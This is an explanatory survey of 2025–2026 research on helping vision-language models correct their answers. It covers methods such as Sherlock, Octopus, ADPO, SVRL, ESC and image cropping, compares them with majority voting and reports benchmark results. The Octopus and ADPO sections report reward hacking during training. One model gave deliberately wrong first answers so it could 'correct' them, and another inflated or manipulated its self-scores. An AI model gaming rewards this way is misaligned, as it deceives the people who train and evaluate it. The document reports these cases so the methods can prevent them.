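Recent models still often fail because they misread images. The developers' report on *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a multimodal model built to act as an agent, describes errors in fine detail and spatial understanding as common "even among the strongest current VLMs". These errors then carry over into the model's later reasoning and actions.

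Some frontier models can take a full second look at an image by using tools to crop, enlarge or rotate it, but they have to choose where to look. *AdaptMMBench* (2026) sorted the errors that GPT-5 made when it could decide whether to use such tools. In 42.3% of them, the visual step went wrong, for example because the model enlarged the wrong part of the image. In another 7.3%, GPT-5 carried out the visual step correctly but still gave a wrong answer. Only 28.8% of the errors were on questions beyond the model's ability.

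## What improves self-correction on images?

Small vision-language models improve little when prompted to review their answers. Some methods train the model to revise its answers or judge them better. Others leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt or show it an enlarged part of the image. An improvement may come from better first answers, new visual information or just more attempts. Comparing a method with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute helps rule out extra attempts as the explanation.

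### Training a model to revise

Ding and Zhang trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to revise its answers. Their method, Sherlock, uses 20,000 annotated examples and has three stages.

1. Imitation. A model trained on 10,000 worked solutions answers another 10,000 questions. Sherlock learns to write the annotated solution to each of these questions, both directly and as a revision of that model's weaker answer.
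2. Preference training. The method cuts an annotated solution at a random step, and the model writes a new ending with visual noise added to the image. The noise tends to make the new ending worse than the original. Training then teaches the model to favour the better ending.
3. Practice without labels. The model answers 5,000 new questions and revises each answer three times. If the three revisions agree, the last one becomes the preferred response. The rejected response keeps the start of the first answer but has a new ending written from a noisy image. The model goes through this stage twice.

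The second and third stages train the model only on the ending of each response because the early steps of a faulty solution may be right. When Ding and Zhang trained on the whole response instead, self-correction got worse during the third stage. They also limited how far the model could move from its earlier version, with a tighter limit for pairs that were cut earlier or had more noise.

The table shows average scores on eight image benchmarks.

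| Stage of training | Direct answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.7 | – |
| Imitation | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Preference training | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Practice, first time | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Practice, second time | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Training raised the direct score by 5.4 points, while revision added only 1.3. Most of the 5.4 points probably came from learning to reason in steps, since LLaVA-CoT scored 63.2 without correction training, though it used 100,000 examples. Learning to revise also improved first answers slightly. With the same 20,000 examples, training by imitation alone gave a direct score of 62.0 when it didn't include correction and 62.8 when it did.

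One published example of self-correction uses an optical illusion in which two equal circles have different backgrounds. When asked whether the left circle is smaller, the model first described the circles as identical but still answered yes, because it compared a circle with the whole right half of the image. It then changed its answer to no. Its first reading of the image was already correct, so the revision fixed an error in reasoning rather than perception.

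Three rounds of revision with Sherlock scored about the same as a majority vote over eight answers from the same model (65.4 versus 65.1) and took half the time. The 0.3-point difference is too small to show that revision is more accurate.

Adding a separately trained verifier reduced the compute the loop needed. On MathVista, revising every answer three times gave 54.0% accuracy and took 13.2 GPU-hours. When the verifier stopped the loop at the first answer it accepted and critiqued each answer it rejected, accuracy rose to 55.9% and compute fell to 8.7 GPU-hours. Using the same verifier to filter answers before a vote gave 55.1% and took 40.2 GPU-hours.

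### Making correction examples from existing answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a correction only if the model makes one. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, measured how rarely this happens. They added "Wait" to responses by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had answered 79.8% of questions correctly. This corrected about 1.5% of the wrong answers, or 0.3% of all answers. Even when they trained a model with a prompt that encouraged correction, fewer than 1% of its responses contained a successful correction.

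Octopus makes more training examples by recombining responses. For each training question, the model writes eight responses, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Octopus can join any first answer to any second answer, which gives 64 combinations. If four responses are right both times and four are wrong both times, none of the eight contains a correction, but joining the four wrong first answers to the four right second answers creates 16 that do.

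Training uses the eight original responses and eight recombined ones, with a balance of successes and failures. The second answer has to be a complete solution so that it still makes sense after a different first answer. Ding and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 examples in this format. But a recombined second answer can't address the particular mistake in the first, because the model wrote it after seeing a different first answer. Octopus may therefore teach the model to solve the problem again more than to find the mistake.

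Octopus gives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing to correct a wrong one and −0.25 for changing a right one to a wrong one. With this reward alone, the model learned after about 200 training steps to reason correctly, state a wrong first answer anyway and then "correct" it. To prevent this, Octopus at first trains only the second answer. Later it trains the first answer too, but only in responses where both answers are right or both are wrong.

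The table shows the average over seven benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Responses written per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8 | 66.6 |
| Octopus without recombination | 8 | 67.4 |
| Octopus with random recombination | 8 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 | 70.7 |
| Octopus | 8 | 71.7 |

Random combinations gave much less of the benefit than carefully chosen ones. But ordinary reinforcement learning came within a point of Octopus when the model wrote 16 responses per question. Octopus has a clearer advantage in training time, since each step took 28% less time than with the 16-response version.

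These averages don't show how much of the improvement comes from correction at test time. On MMStar, one of the benchmarks, second answers were more accurate than first answers, and adding more markers to prompt further revisions raised accuracy again. However, each Octopus response contains two full solutions, and the main results don't include a majority vote, so it is unclear whether voting would use the same computation better.

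### Training the check

*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to answer a question and then score its answer from 0 to 1. At test time, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method, ADPO, is best-of-N with self-verification and doesn't revise the answers.

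Rewarding the model for scores that match whether each answer is right fails when most answers are right, because the model can get a high reward by scoring every answer as right. In one run, nearly all scores reached 1 within 17 training steps. ADPO instead rewards the model for scoring right answers above wrong ones. Each answer is compared with answers of the opposite kind, right or wrong, and its reward is the share of those comparisons in which the right answer has the higher score. If a right answer scores 0.8 and the two wrong answers to the same question score 0.9 and 0.3, the right answer's reward is 0.5.

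Adding this reward to the reward for a correct answer let the model earn a high total by writing an obviously wrong answer and giving it a low score. ADPO therefore applies the two rewards separately, so that the correctness reward affects only how the model writes answers and the ranking reward affects only how it scores them.

The table shows accuracy on MathVista for versions of Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Training and selection | 1 answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 12 answers |
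|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, majority vote | 62.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| ADPO, highest score | 62.4% | 64.8% | 65.0% | 65.3% |

Single answers were about equally accurate, so the gain comes from better selection. With eight answers, ADPO took slightly longer than voting (2.6 seconds per question versus 2.1), but even voting over 12 answers scored lower than ADPO with four. However, Qiu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes answers similar and may have made voting less effective. On MMMU, ADPO's lead with eight answers was only one point.

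On MathVista, ADPO's scores improved accuracy only when it scored its own answers. When it scored eight answers from the ordinarily trained model, the chosen answers were right 60.5% of the time, less often than a single answer from that model. On ReasonSeg, where the model has to locate a described object in an image, the same procedure raised the ordinarily trained model's score from 59.5 to 61.1. In the text experiments, untrained verifiers usually did better on other models' answers than on their own. ADPO showed the opposite pattern on MathVista, probably because it was trained on its own answers.

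#### Checking the evidence

In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to check search results. The agent answers questions that need facts from outside the image, such as how long the bird in a photograph incubates its eggs. It can search with the image to identify the bird, then search the web for the incubation period. In an earlier agent of this kind, nearly 45% of the search results were irrelevant.

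SVRL trains an agent to mark every result as useful or not after each search, before it continues. During training, GPT-5 sees the correct answer and labels the same results. The agent gets a higher reward when its marks match GPT-5's, but only if its final answer is right. SVRL also rewards varied search queries and penalises searching for answers that the model already knew before training.

SVRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the factual benchmark FVQA to 65.3%, compared with 56.4% for an improved version of the earlier agent. The agent also searched on fewer questions, 61.4% instead of 80.3%. Verification training accounts for only part of the accuracy gain, since a version trained with the search penalty but without verification reached 59.9%.

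The trained check is still lenient. Judged by GPT-5's labels, it kept 97% of the useful results but rejected only 42% of the useless ones. Even so, the agent used evidence somewhat better than the earlier agent did. When it had a good query and at least one useful result, it answered wrongly 29.1% of the time, down from 33.8%.

Sathish and colleagues also gave both agents up to 15 parallel searches per question and combined the answers, mainly by majority vote. The earlier agent stopped improving after about five searches, while SVRL kept improving. Voting was therefore not a substitute for the training, at least on the 256 questions tested.

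### Emotional prompts

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve answers without training by adding an emotional message to the prompt. A separate verifier model reads the first answer. If it rejects the answer, the original model receives the question again with the message in front, and the verifier chooses between the old and new answers. In the published algorithm, the second prompt doesn't include the first answer, so the model makes a new attempt instead of revising the first. Because of this, and because another model does the judging, ESC is closer to best-of-two sampling than to self-correction.

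The gains on reasoning were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 22.2% to 23.4% on MathVista, and Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at 56.1%. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image, Qwen2-VL rose from about 51% to 80%, but this mainly reflects a faulty baseline, since the original model had almost never answered yes.

The best evidence that emotion matters comes from a safety benchmark of harmful requests. LLaVA complied with 71.6% of the requests at first, 49.3% after a plain instruction to review its answer, and 31.2% after the emotional message. All conditions used the same verifier. But a message that makes a model more cautious can increase refusals without helping it find errors, and Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison only on safety. Their main results also don't include a majority-vote comparison, although ESC can use two answers and two verifier calls per question.

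### Looking at the image again

A second look at an image can reveal details that the model missed at normal size. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) first estimates how uncertain Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about its answer. The estimate combines the spread of the token probabilities, the spread of the model's attention over the image (the weight it gives to each part as it writes), disagreement among repeated answers, and the use of words such as "possibly".

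If the uncertainty is high, the software finds regions that received little attention, enlarges them and asks a specific question about each one. In one example, a cluttered table had no fork on it, but the model gave an 85% probability that there was one, since tables often have forks. After the model looked at enlarged views of the table, the probability fell to 42% and then to 12%.

The table separates the procedure's effects on 3,000 POPE questions. Some questions are about objects in the image, and others are about absent objects that often appear with them.

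| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 75.9% |
| Refinement without uncertainty guidance | 77.2% |
| Full procedure without enlarged crops | 78.1% |
| Full procedure | 80.6% |

The extra rounds added 2.2 points without enlarged crops and 4.7 with them, so new visual detail accounts for about half of the gain. The first round gave 2.8 of the 4.7 points, and the third only 0.8. The share of "yes" answers also fell from 68% to 56%, so part of the improvement may reflect a general shift towards "no".

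Other experiments suggest that the evidence matters more than the extra round. *Kestrel* (2026) checks claims about an image using outlines, boxes and enlarged crops. Adding the component that gathers this evidence improved its POPE results more than adding refinement guided by a verifier. When a model is unsure, *SEE* (2026) has it choose regions to enlarge, answer from each and combine the answers in a vote weighted by confidence. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks of small objects from 72.4% to 78.2%. Random crops and a fixed grid of crops did much worse, so the gain depends on finding the right part of the image.

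A model can sometimes recover from a bad choice of crop, though each additional look requires another tool call. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that saw a crop without the target lowered its estimate that the target was there and raised its estimates for other locations. *ZoomLynx* (2026) trains an agent to recover in this way, and to decline to answer if it can't find enough evidence within its budget.

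*SIEVES* (2026) examined 6,183 cases in which a model had answered before its first crop. The final answer differed from the earlier one in 16% of them, but this figure includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, so it doesn't show whether cropping helps.

Enlarging the image also can't fix every kind of error. On a small benchmark of open-ended questions, Sanogo and Ardiccioni's procedure reduced false claims about objects' attributes by 12.2 percentage points but false claims about relationships by only 5.4. A model may mistake walking for running because it misinterprets the pose, even when the person is clearly visible.

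Training could teach a model when to look again, but the first attempts in the training examples should resemble the model's own. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) turns ordinary image questions into dialogues in which a user asks the model to re-examine the image before giving a final answer. The instructions for making these dialogues call for a "plausible initial scan", so the first attempt may not be one the trained model would make. In text-only training, a similar mismatch left models better at correcting old mistakes than their own new ones.

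### What a vote costs when there is an image

Sanogo and Ardiccioni estimate that their procedure takes about eight times the computation of a direct answer. They did not compare it with a majority vote, although the procedure already generates three extra answers to estimate uncertainty, and these could have been used for the vote.

Voting on image questions can be surprisingly cheap. Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *AVIS*, approximate the cost of K answers as

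cost = V + c(n + KT),

where V is the cost of encoding the image, n is the number of image and question tokens, T is the number of tokens in an answer and c is the cost per token. The model processes the image and question once, and every answer reuses the result. Only the last term grows with the number of answers. When an image takes up far more tokens than the answer, five answers cost little more than one.

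The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over five | Computation compared with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 67.5% | 70.5% | 1.45 times |
| MathVision | 22.4% | 27.0% | 1.71 times |
| DocVQA (documents) | 81.4% | 89.7% | 1.06 times |
| MMBench | 81.4% | 88.3% | 1.32 times |
| POPE | 84.3% | 84.9% | 1.19 times |

A comparison that counts only answers or model calls can therefore overstate how much compute voting uses. A text revision can also reuse the processed image if the start of the prompt stays the same. An enlarged crop is a new image, so the model has to process it separately.

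On POPE, voting over five answers added only 0.6 points and voting over seven added 0.5, which suggests that voting would not have matched Sanogo and Ardiccioni's 4.7-point gain. The evidence is indirect because Jeddi and colleagues used a different set-up and did not report the harder POPE questions separately.

AVIS adjusts the number of votes and doesn't test revision. It discards about three-quarters of the image tokens and uses some of the saved computation to generate extra answers. In a right-or-wrong vote, using five independent answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, lowers a 40% chance to 32%, and can add little to a 95% chance. AVIS therefore gives the most votes, up to seven, to questions that seem hard but solvable. On MathVista, it scored 68.1% with less than half the computation of a single ordinary answer. But it estimates difficulty from the image alone, so an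 easy question and a hard one about the same picture get the same number of votes.
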